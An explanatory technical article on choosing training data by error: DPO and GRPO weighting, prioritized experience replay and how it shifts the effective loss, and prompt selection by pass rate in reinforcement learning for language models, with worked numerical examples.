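# Choosing training data by error: what loss-prioritized selection reinforces in language models

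## What does it mean to choose training data by error?

Loss-prioritized data selection is a family of techniques for training machine-learning models that score each example by how badly the current model does on it, then train more on the examples with the worst scores. Examples that the model already handles well appear less often or are dropped. Before today's chatbots, researchers used the idea to train agents to play video games. In that version, called prioritized experience replay, an agent returns most often to the moments it predicted worst. Developers of language models now use versions of it to choose mathematics problems, programming tasks and written instructions.

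Choosing training data by error is mainly a way to save money. A model gains little from a problem it always solves, and computing time is expensive, especially when the model has to write out long answers before it can learn from them. But error can be a crude guide to usefulness. A model may do badly on an example because it has something to learn there, because somebody labelled the example wrongly, or because the task is beyond its ability. Training examples also shape how a model behaves as well as what it can do, so a rule for picking examples indirectly selects behaviour too.

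### Three kinds of post-training

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining on a very large body of text makes the network good at continuing documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Modern post-training typically combines supervised fine-tuning, Direct Preference Optimization and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model, Olmo 3 Think, that was trained with all three in that order.

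Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on finished example responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective as maximizing the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is the negative of this sum. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The correction also grows with the error, because training pushes up the model's raw score for the correct token in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.1 for the likely token and 0.99 for the unlikely one.

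Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works from preference pairs, two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one. Older methods first trained a separate reward model on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip that step. They compare the model in training with a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood after SFT, and define an implicit reward for a response y:

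r(y) = β × log [ probability of y under the model / probability of y under the reference ]

The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, and it carries a weight of σ( r(worse) − r(better) ). At the start of training the model equals its reference, both rewards are zero, and every pair has weight 0.5. Later, a pair that the model orders correctly with a margin of 2 has weight 0.12, while a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin has weight 0.88. DPO therefore leans toward its own errors before anyone adds a selection rule on top.

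Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. The model being trained writes its own responses, called rollouts, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running tests on code. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

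### One group of eight rollouts

Reinforcement learning compares each reward with a baseline, because a reward of 1 for a correct answer carries little information if the model always solves that problem. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods trained a second large model to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead has the model answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

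Suppose the model answers one mathematics problem eight times and gets it right three times. The average reward, 3/8 = 0.375, is also the estimate of the pass rate p. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The positive and negative totals cancel (3 × 0.625 = 5 × 0.375), so training on the group moves probability from the wrong rollouts to the right ones. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including those in a clumsy or mistaken step on the way to a right answer.

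If all eight rollouts are wrong, the average reward is 0, and if all eight are right, it is 1. Either way, every advantage is 0, so the reward doesn't change the model, even though generating the rollouts took as much compute as usual.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Here that is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484, and the advantages become about +1.29 and −0.77. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the division because dividing changes how much different questions count, which leaves the advantages at +0.625 and −0.375. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update for a prompt is the average direction of the correct rollouts minus the average direction of the wrong ones, times a multiplier. The multiplier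 is the standard deviation with the division, and the standard deviation squared without it. For groups of eight, this works out as follows.

| Correct rollouts | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier without division | Multiplier with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 3 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 4 | +0.500 | −0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
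| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong | 0 | 0 |

An evenly split group has the largest multiplier with or without the division, but the division narrows the gap. A group with one success has 44% of the even split's multiplier without the division and 66% with it.

If rollouts are independent and the true pass rate is p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With G = 8, this is about 2% at p = 0.375. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that it is 43% at p = 0.9, and at p = 0.95 it is 66%. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem that the model solves one time in twenty also gives no training signal in about two groups out of three. Much of the interest in selecting prompts comes from this arithmetic.

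### Scores for error

There is no agreed measure of how hard an example is. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, separates complexity, which depends only on the example (its length or number of reasoning steps), from difficulty, which also depends on the model. The scores below all measure difficulty, so they go out of date as the model learns.

Among measures of error, loss requires the least extra computation because training already computes it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it carries the same information. Some variants try to separate how hard the task is from how predictable the text is. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes one that divides the loss on a response given its instruction by the loss on the response alone, so that an instruction doesn't seem easy just because its response is easy to predict.

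The gradient norm is the size of the parameter change that one example would produce. It usually rises with the loss, but two examples with equal losses can have quite different gradients. Another option is the variance of the gradients over training, which *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) lists alongside the model's confidence in the given label.

The temporal-difference (TD) error is the difference between an agent's estimate of a move's value and the revised estimate it can calculate after making the move. Suppose an agent values a move at 2. It makes the move, collects 1 point, and values the best next move at 5. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9, the revised estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the TD error is 5.5 − 2 = 3.5. GRPO keeps no value estimates and therefore has no TD error, so its users use the pass rate instead.

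Measuring a pass rate requires generating rollouts, and a few rollouts give only a rough estimate. With three successes in eight, the standard error is about 0.17. One baseline in *Uncertainty Under the Curve* (2025) makes four attempts at each problem, removes the problems with pass rates of 0 or 1, and keeps those with the lowest rates among the rest. With four attempts, the only possible rates between 0 and 1 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

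That paper itself proposes scoring the model's uncertainty, which it computes in a single pass from the entropy of the token probabilities (how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens). This score needs no label, but uncertainty differs from error because a model that is confidently wrong has low entropy and a high loss.

### Where a score can act

A score does nothing until it enters the training loop somewhere, and there are four places where it can.

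A trainer can use error scores to choose which stored experience to reuse. Reusing stored experience is called replay, and prioritized replay draws high-scoring items more often. Most reinforcement learning on language models has no such store. Yang and colleagues describe the trainer as using fresh rollouts for a few gradient steps and then discarding them.

Trainers can use error to choose which prompts the model generates answers to. They might skip prompts with a predicted pass rate near 0 or 1, or sample prompts by the priority p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, which is highest when the model succeeds half the time. *LongZero* (2026) has the model write its own questions and attempt each one in small batches, and keeps a question for training as soon as it has one right and one wrong answer.

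Selection by error can decide which finished groups of rollouts enter the update. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) generates rollouts for four times as many prompts as it needs and keeps only groups with an average reward above 0 and no higher than 0.8. For right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, that would mean one to six correct rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues stress that filtering prompts can avoid generating the rollouts, whereas discarding a finished group saves none of the compute used to generate it.

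Finally, a score can set how much each example already in the batch counts. The DPO weight and the division in GRPO both do this. Weights can also counteract selection. An importance weight shrinks the updates from examples that the sampler draws too often and enlarges the updates from those it draws too rarely.

These decisions all affect an example's influence on the model, which over many steps is its share of the samples times the size of the update it produces each time. If ten of a thousand examples show a particular habit, such as apologizing before answering, they make up 1% of the training under uniform sampling. If the sampler draws each of them five times as often as the others, their share rises to 50/1,040, or 4.8%. If each of them also produces an update twice as large, they account for 9.2% of the total length of all updates. That is about nine times their share under uniform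 sampling with equal updates, even though the dataset is unchanged.

When the score and the update both grow with error, the two effects multiply. In the DPO example, the wrongly ordered pair had about 7 times the weight of the correctly ordered one. Sampling pairs in proportion to that weight as well would give the wrongly ordered pair about 55 times the influence, other things being equal. In RLVR, however, a prompt on which every rollout fails produces no update, so it has no influence no matter how often it is sampled.

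Training on one example also changes the model's loss on others. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* uses the usual approximation for this effect, the inner product of the two examples' gradients, which is positive if the updates point in similar directions and negative if they conflict. Frequently sampled examples can therefore change the model's responses to prompts that look nothing like them.

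### Three reasons for a high error

A model can score 0 out of 8 on a mathematics problem for different reasons, and the checker returns the same eight zeros in each case. The problem may call for a technique that the model has rarely met, and a little more practice would be enough. The answer key may have 42 where it should have 24, and the model found the right answer eight times. Or the problem may need a longer chain of reasoning than the model can carry through.

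Further training has a different effect in each case. If the model has not yet learned an example, the error on it falls as the model learns, and the method then selects other examples instead. People design these methods for this case.

When a label is wrong, a model that predicts the right answer gets a high loss, and the loss falls only as the model learns the mistake. The same problem occurs in RLVR. Suppose the answer key is wrong and one rollout in eight happens to give the key's wrong answer. That rollout gets an advantage of +0.875, and the seven correct rollouts get −0.125 each. The measured pass rate is 0.125, which could equally come from a hard problem that the model sometimes solves, so a filter that removes only groups whose rollouts all get the same reward keeps the problem. The defect can also be in the source material. *LongZero* gives the example of a question whose source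 documents assign conflicting values to the same attribute. Random labels are worse in one respect, because there is nothing to learn. If a fair coin decides a yes-or-no label, the best possible prediction is 50%, and the average loss stays at about 0.69 unless the model memorizes the individual labels.

The third case is a task beyond the model. Gholipour and colleagues describe some prompts as "essentially unsolvable under any reasonable sampling budget", so whether a problem counts as unlearnable or just not yet learned depends partly on how many rollouts the trainer is willing to sample. A problem with a true pass rate of one in a thousand has less than a 1% chance of at least one success in eight rollouts, but a 63% chance in a thousand.

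Changing the score does not remove the ambiguity. Wu notes that a model's uncertainty rises with both noisy labels and difficulty, and that very hard examples may be the ones that contain noise or ambiguous labels. To tell difficult examples from badly labeled ones, a trainer needs information besides the error, such as a second check of the label, another model's answer, or a record of whether the error falls with training. *SABRE* (2026), a method for building tests of models that read images, has the same problem because it keeps only the items that a filtering model gets wrong. According to the paper, such a failure measures an item's difficulty but not its validity, so a person has to check every item that is kept.

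## How does prioritized replay work, and what loss does it minimize?

A game-playing agent with a replay memory stores a transition after every move, recording the situation, the move, the reward and the next situation. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent that learned to play Atari games from the screen image, kept its latest million transitions and trained on small random batches of them. It used each transition eight times on average before a newer one replaced it.

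*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) replays transitions with large TD errors more often. Ideally, an agent would favor the transitions it can learn most from, but nobody can measure that directly. The TD error is a convenient substitute because the learning algorithm already computes it.

### From TD errors to sampling probabilities

Each transition i gets a priority equal to the size of its TD error δ plus a small constant:

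pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

The constant ε keeps a transition from disappearing when its error reaches zero. The chance of drawing transition i is then

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

The exponent α controls how strongly priority affects sampling. At α = 0 sampling is uniform, and at α = 1 a transition with twice the priority is sampled twice as often. Schaul and colleagues chose 0.6 after a coarse search on a few games. A new transition enters the memory with the highest priority so far, so it is likely to be replayed early, and each replay replaces its priority with the latest error.

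A second version ranks the errors by size and sets p = 1/rank, so the largest error in memory gets priority 1 whether it is 10 or 1,000. *Prioritized Experience Replay* predicted that this version would cope better with outliers, but the two performed similarly. The paper suggests that this may be because DQN already clips large rewards and errors.

Drawing some transitions more often than others changes what the agent learns, so the method also gives each update an importance weight:

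wᵢ = ( 1 / (N × P(i)) )^β

Here N is the number of transitions in memory. With β = 1, the weights cancel the uneven sampling on average, and with β = 0 they have no effect. Schaul and colleagues raise β steadily from 0.4 to 1 over training, reasoning that bias matters most near the end because the agent's behavior and targets are still changing before then. They also divide all the weights by the largest one, so that weighting never enlarges an update.

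Suppose a memory holds three transitions, with α = 0.6 and ε too small to matter.

| Size of TD error | Chance of being drawn | Weight at β = 0.4 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 63% | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 1 | 1 |

At β = 1, the chance times the weight is the same in every row, as intended. But the average weight has dropped from 0.51 to 0.22, so dividing by the largest weight slows learning as β rises. Schaul and colleagues compare this to lowering the step size. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, point out that when the largest weight comes from the current batch, the divisor varies from batch to batch, which changes the expected update. In a batch of one, the weight is always 1, so nothing is corrected.

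These formulas have outlived the Atari agents: *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from them to replay language-model rollouts.

### The Blind Cliffwalk

Schaul and colleagues motivate the method with an artificial task called the Blind Cliffwalk. The agent starts at one end of a row of n states. In each state, one of two actions moves it forward and the other ends the episode. The only reward, worth 1, comes at the far end. The correct action alternates along the row, so the agent can't learn a shortcut such as always choosing the same action. Random play succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ.

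The researchers filled the replay memory with every possible sequence of actions. For n = 16, that makes 131,070 transitions, and exactly one contains a reward. Uniform replay needs 131,070 draws on average to find it once, and the agent learns almost nothing from the draws before that.

Prioritized replay picks out the rewarded transition because its TD error is large. Replaying it raises the estimated value of the last state. This creates a TD error on the step leading into that state, so that step is replayed next, and the process continues back to the start. An agent with an oracle that always picked the transition that would most reduce the overall error learned exponentially faster than one with uniform replay. Choosing by TD error also cut the number of updates by a large factor.

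The task suits the method unusually well because nothing in it is random and nearly all the stored experience is redundant. Even here, the version that always replays the largest error needs random starting estimates. If every estimate starts at zero, the unrewarded transitions have no error and stay at the bottom of the queue until the other errors shrink below numerical precision.

### Results on Atari

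Schaul and colleagues added prioritized replay to DQN and tested it on 49 Atari games. The prioritized agent did better on 41 of them, and the median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

That headline result came from an early version of the method, which used ranks without importance weights and limited the bias by lowering α from 0.5 to 0 over training. The full method, with weights, was tested on Double DQN, a stronger agent that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values, and the gain was smaller. Across 57 games, the median score rose from 111% to 128% with proportional priorities and to 113% with ranks. With proportional priorities, the agent beat the baseline on 42 games and reached the baseline's median peak performance in 38% of the training time.

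The prioritized agents also used a step size four times smaller, because large errors produce large gradients, and an agent that keeps selecting high-error examples would otherwise take bigger steps than one that samples uniformly. The agents therefore differed in step size as well as sampling, and each score came from a single training run.

"Prioritized Experience Replay" also reports tests of full correction, with β = 1 throughout, on a few games. Learning started more slowly than with uncorrected priorities, but the agent was less likely to settle too early on a poor strategy and sometimes ended up better. Full correction still beat uniform replay on average, so the bias that the weights remove doesn't explain all of the benefit of prioritization in those games.

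### Weaknesses the authors named

Most of the paper's warnings concern the greedy version, which always replays the transition with the largest error. Updating every priority after every training step would take too much computation, so the agent updates only the priorities of the transitions it replays. A transition with a small error on its first visit may therefore drop out of memory before it is ever replayed. Random rewards cause spikes in the error that have nothing to do with learning, and because the agent computes its targets from its own estimates, mistakes in those estimates add more noise. The agent also trains on a small, repetitive part of its experience and can overfit to it.

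Random sampling with α below 1 reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. With α = 0.6, a transition with a thousandth of the usual priority is sampled about 1.6% as often as the others. If the others get eight replays each before they leave the memory, it gets about 0.13 on average. Its recorded error doesn't change until it is replayed, even if the agent has become much worse at predicting it.

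Schaul and colleagues also say that the TD error is a poor guide where transitions are unlearnable. They tried prioritizing by the change in a transition's error since its last replay, a change that should be small for pure noise. This did no better than the error itself, but they caution that their test environments had very little randomness.

### Priorities change the loss

Prioritized replay can affect both the speed of training and the loss it minimizes. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) proved in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* that training on prioritized samples with one loss has the same expected gradient as training on uniform samples with a different loss.

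The new loss follows from multiplying three factors. Suppose the original loss is |δ|^τ / τ, where τ = 2 gives squared error and τ = 1 gives absolute error.

- The chance of drawing a transition is proportional to |δ|^α.
- Its importance weight is proportional to |δ|^(−αβ).
- The gradient of its loss has size |δ|^(τ − 1).

The product is |δ|^(τ + α − αβ − 1), which is the gradient, up to a constant, of a loss with exponent

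τ + α − αβ

The derivation assumes that priorities are up to date and ignores ε. With squared error, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 2 + 0.6 − 0.24 = 2.36, and only β = 1 returns it to 2. Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, independently found that with α = 1 and no weights, squared error becomes cubic error.

A higher exponent makes large errors count for more. The effect is easiest to see with a single gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The numbers here are a derivation from the theorem and do not come from an experiment. If the agent's estimate is q and the exponent is m, training minimizes

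0.1 × (10 − q)^m + 0.9 × q^m

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 10 / (1 + 9^(1/(m − 1))).

| Loss and sampling | Exponent | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, uniform sampling or β = 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Squared error, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.36 | 1.66 |
| Squared error, α = 0.6, β = 0 | 2.6 | 2.02 |
| Squared error, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 2.50 |
| Absolute error, α = 0.6, β = 0 | 1.6 | 0.25 |

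The true average is 1. Without weights, the estimate settles at 2.02 because the sampler draws a win 20.2% of the time, about twice as often as wins happen. An agent with an estimate of 1.66 would choose the gamble, worth only 1 on average, over a guaranteed 1.5.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested almost exactly this situation. In their OutlierBandit task, a safe action always pays 2, while a risky one pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. The formula above predicts an estimate of about 3.3 for the risky action at α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, well above the safe 2. They compared ordinary prioritized replay with a version that keeps the priorities of state-action pairs but samples evenly among the stored outcomes of each pair. With β fixed at 0.4, ordinary prioritized replay earned 0.954 less on average over training, nearly the whole difference between the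 two actions. With β = 1, the gap nearly disappeared (−0.007). When β rose over training in the usual way, every agent eventually learned to choose the safe action, but the one using ordinary prioritized replay took much longer.

The original Atari agents were partly protected from this because DQN normally uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. For large errors τ is therefore 1, and the exponent at the usual settings is 1.36. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that the outlier problem explains why prioritized replay did badly in simulated robot control, where the standard algorithms use squared error.

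A higher exponent can help early in training. Pan and colleagues prove that minimizing cubic error can shrink large errors faster than minimizing squared error. In their example, 1,000 predictions each start with an error of 2. Cubic error is ahead until the errors reach about 0.57, then falls behind because its gradient fades as the errors shrink. By the same equations, reducing the errors to 0.1 takes about 3.0 units of time with squared error and 9.5 with cubic.

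The argument also applies to a language model's loss. Sampling examples in proportion to their loss L has the same expected gradient as uniform sampling with L²/2. Suppose 90% of the training labels for a question are "yes" and 10% are "no". Ordinary training leads the model to give "yes" a probability of 0.9. With sampling in proportion to the loss and no importance weights, the optimal probability is about 0.71, because the sampler draws the "no" labels 29% of the time. The result is the same whether the "no" labels are mistakes or legitimate exceptions.

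### LAP and PAL

If sampling and loss are tied together, an engineer can fix one by adjusting the other. Fujimoto and colleagues propose two repairs. One, Loss-Adjusted Prioritized replay (LAP), keeps prioritized sampling but drops the importance weights, uses the Huber loss, and sets the priority to |δ|^α or 1, whichever is larger. Transitions with errors below 1, where the Huber loss is quadratic, all have the same chance of being drawn. For larger errors, the effective loss has exponent 1 + α, which never exceeds 2. The minimum priority also ensures that transitions with tiny errors can still be drawn.

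The Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL) gives the same expected gradient with uniform sampling. It is quadratic for errors up to 1 and grows as |δ|^(1 + α) above that, and the whole loss is divided by the average priority. It takes a few lines of code and doesn't store priorities in the replay memory.

Neither repair recovers the true average in the gamble above. With α = 0.4, the value Fujimoto and colleagues use for PAL, the estimate would settle at about 0.28 (again a derivation). Outliers no longer pull the estimate toward them, but the agent now undervalues a gamble that depends on a rare win. They accept some movement toward the median, which is 0 here, because it makes training less sensitive to errors in the agent's own targets. That could be a bad tradeoff for an agent that has to weigh rare, large outcomes correctly.

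Two methods with the same expected gradient can still differ in how noisy their updates are. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that noise is lowest when every update has the same size and large errors are sampled more often. LAP does this for errors above 1, so it should have an advantage over PAL wherever noise matters.

On five simulated robot tasks, prioritization added no meaningful benefit, and the improvement came entirely from the changed loss. The researchers added each method to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, TD3 scored 6,438 on its own and 5,629 with ordinary prioritized replay. LAP, which combines prioritization with a changed loss, scored 7,856. PAL, which changes the loss without prioritizing, scored 8,266.

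On Atari, however, LAP beat ordinary prioritized replay on nine of ten games, with a mean gain of 53% and a median gain of 25%, while PAL did worse than ordinary prioritized replay on six of the ten. The authors attribute this to long games and sparse rewards, which make finding the informative transition more important, as in the Blind Cliffwalk.

### Trouble with actor-critic methods

TD3 is an actor-critic method. One network, the critic, estimates how good an action is, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. Such methods are common in robot control because the agent has infinitely many possible actions and can't compare them one by one.

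Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, argue that prioritized replay is bad for the actor in particular. A large TD error often means that the critic's estimates are wrong for that transition. The critic can correct itself there, but the actor is taking directions from a critic that doesn't yet know the answer. Their proof rests on an identity, in which γ is the discount factor:

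TD error = γ × (overestimate at the next step) − (overestimate at this step)

If the TD error isn't zero, the critic must be wrong about at least one of the two steps. But the critic can also be wrong about both steps when the TD error is zero. With γ = 0.9, this happens if it overestimates this step by 4.5 and the next by 5. A small TD error is therefore weak evidence that the critic is right, and Saglam and colleagues claim a link between TD error and the critic's estimation error only for some transitions.

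Saglam and colleagues' remedy, LA3P, trains the critic on transitions with large errors and the actor on transitions with small ones. Both networks also train on a shared batch of uniformly sampled transitions, because training could become unstable if they never trained on the same ones. The critic uses the LAP and PAL losses. Saglam and colleagues report better results than uniform sampling, ordinary prioritized replay and LAP on standard robot-control benchmarks. The results for PAL suggest that the loss accounts for at least part of the original problem, since changing the loss alone turned a drop in the humanoid score into a gain.

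### When uniform replay does as well

Many later comparisons have been less favorable than the first Atari results. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested several versions on a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the end, a task where prioritization should do well. Prioritization helped when the agent only predicted values and stored them in a table, but uniform replay was as good or better once the agent also had to choose its own actions.

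With neural networks, a version of the method without α or importance weights got worse before it got better. The researchers attribute this to the agent replaying the rewarded transition so often that the network raises its estimates for neighboring states too. The inflated estimates produce new errors, which lead to more replay. Computing the targets from an older, frozen copy of the network reduced the problem, but the gain over uniform replay was then small.

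Panahi and colleagues then ran four small control tasks with 100 random seeds each, and no prioritized version learned faster than uniform replay. One version prioritized by an estimate of the expected TD error, which averages out randomness. It was steadier but still no better than uniform replay, so noisy rewards can't fully explain why prioritization didn't help.

Outdated priorities are another possible cause, but the evidence conflicts. Pan and colleagues found that refreshing every priority after each update clearly helped, both in a curve-fitting test and on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Panahi and colleagues refreshed priorities every ten steps and saw no benefit with neural networks, including on Mountain Car. Pan and colleagues deliberately used a very small network, in which each update disturbs many other estimates,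 so outdated priorities may matter mainly in that setting.

Prioritized replay may not be worth using on simple tasks. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) compares it with uniform replay on balancing a pole on a cart. Prioritized replay was slightly more efficient but no more accurate, and each run took about two minutes, compared with 20 seconds for uniform replay. Much of the extra time depends on the code, though. Fujimoto and colleagues measured a 14% increase in running time with their own implementation and 229% with a widely used one.

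Rare, extreme rewards harm prioritized replay the most. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof trained agents on five small Atari-like games after adding noise that left the average reward unchanged. The noise lowered a positive reward by 30 with probability 0.02 and otherwise raised it by about 0.61. The table gives the average score over training, measured on the games without the noise. The last column shows their corrected version, which still uses priorities to choose what kind of situation to revisit, then draws evenly from similar stored transitions.

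| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritized replay | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Prioritized replay's performance collapsed on four of the five games. Drawing outcomes evenly recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the main cause was replaying rare outcomes too often. But even with this correction, prioritized replay did not clearly beat uniform replay on any of the five games, and it did worse on Freeway.

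Prioritized replay can still help when rewards are noisy. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a small maze with random rewards near the start and a large, reliable one at the end. Prioritized replay replayed the random rewards far too often, yet it still learned faster than uniform replay. Prioritizing by an estimate of how much the agent could still learn, instead of by TD error, worked even better, both in the maze and in the median score across 57 Atari games.

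## How are prompts chosen in reinforcement learning, and what goal results?

Prioritized replay selects from an agent's stored experience. Reinforcement learning on language models usually doesn't store experience for reuse, so trainers select earlier, by choosing which prompts the model will attempt. They rank prompts by pass rate, and many methods favor those the model solves about half the time.

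### From advantages to p(1 − p)

Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, derives this preference from the size of the advantages. Suppose the model writes N rollouts for a prompt and a fraction p of them are correct. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, each of the Np correct rollouts has an advantage of 1 − p, and each of the N(1 − p) wrong ones has −p. These add up to zero, so Fatemi squares them before averaging:

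[ Np × (1 − p)² + N(1 − p) × p² ] / N = p(1 − p)

The result, p(1 − p), is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Bay and Yearick found the same multiplier for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It ranges from zero, when every answer in a group gets the same reward, to 0.25, when the rewards are evenly split.

The derivation assumes that advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation. With that division, the mean squared advantage is exactly 1 for every mixed group, whether one rollout is right or four are. The formula therefore applies to GRPO without the division, which is the version Fatemi trained with. It measures only how strongly training on a prompt pushes the model, which may differ from how much the model learns.

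### What a pass rate costs

A prompt's current pass rate is unknown until the model has tried it, and generating the attempts is the step that takes the most compute. The selection methods differ mainly in how they avoid generating useless attempts.

DAPO, a training recipe that Qiying Yu and colleagues published in 2025, generates a full group of rollouts for each prompt before filtering. Its dynamic sampling then discards the groups in which every reward is the same and draws more prompts until the batch is full. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and reported in *Act Only When It Pays* that the share of prompts with mixed rewards kept falling, to around 20% late in training. At that rate, filling a batch takes about five times as many rollouts as it would without filtering. The filtering did improve accuracy over plain GRPO, so its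 value depends on whether the improvement justifies the extra rollouts.

*Act Only When It Pays* introduces GRESO, a method that uses each prompt's history to decide whether to skip it before generation. In the paper's experiments, over 90% of the prompts with unanimous results in one pass through the data had also been unanimous in an earlier pass. But about 20% of the prompts that had once produced a unanimous group later gave mixed results again, so dropping them permanently would lose useful material. GRESO instead skips a prompt with probability 1 − q^z, where z is the number of unanimous groups in a row and q is a number between 0 and 1. If q were 0.5, the trainer would skip a prompt half the time after one unanimous group and 87.5% of the time after three.

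The record-keeping takes almost no compute, but it can't save any rollouts on prompts the model has never tried. Zheng and colleagues report that GRESO made generation up to 2.4 times faster and overall training up to 2.0 times faster than with dynamic sampling, without losing accuracy. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters.

A trainer can also turn the history into an estimate of the pass rate itself. MoPPS, a method that Yun Qu and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps a Bayesian estimate for each prompt. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, describe a version inspired by it. They keep running counts of a prompt's rollouts and successes, and shrink both counts by a constant factor before adding new results, because old results describe an older model. The estimate is then

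(successes + a) / (rollouts + a + b)

where a and b encode a guess made before seeing any results. Take a = b = 1 and a factor of 0.5. A prompt that fails eight times out of eight gets an estimate of 1/10, so a run of bad luck doesn't fix it at zero. If the next group has three successes, the counts become 3 successes in 12 rollouts, and the estimate rises to 4/14, or 0.29. That is a little below the latest group's 0.375 because the earlier failures still count.

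Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, choose prompts without needing earlier results for them. They train a second model, called a value model, to predict the main model's pass rate on a prompt before any attempt. They update it throughout training and select prompts with predicted pass rates near 50%. On two mathematics datasets, this found such prompts 12.1 and 16.9 times faster than generating rollouts did. These speedups apply only to finding prompts, which is one part of a training run, and the trainer must also maintain the second model.

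A pass rate of 50% may not be the best target either. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trains its selector on how much the model improves, and reports better results than Prompt Curriculum Learning. The comparison used each method's best score within the first 100 training steps on a 3-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about longer training.

The option that needs the least compute is to label each problem's difficulty once and train from easy problems to hard ones. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested several such schedules on deductive reasoning and found no consistent gain over uniform sampling, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning.

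### Fatemi's scheduler

Fatemi uses p(1 − p) as the priority in a scheduler close to the greedy version of prioritized replay. The scheduler keeps problems in a heap, which makes it quick to find the one with the highest priority. At each step, it takes out the top few problems, has the model attempt each one several times, trains on the results, and puts the problems back with new priorities. The sorting takes negligible time compared with generating the rollouts.

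As in prioritized replay, a problem's priority changes only when the scheduler selects it. Fatemi therefore periodically retests problems that the model always solves or always fails, and draws one in every eight batches at random from the heap.

Untried problems also need a starting priority. Fatemi set it to 0.2, below the 0.234 given to a problem solved in three or five of eight attempts. The scheduler could then return to a promising problem without first trying every problem in the dataset.

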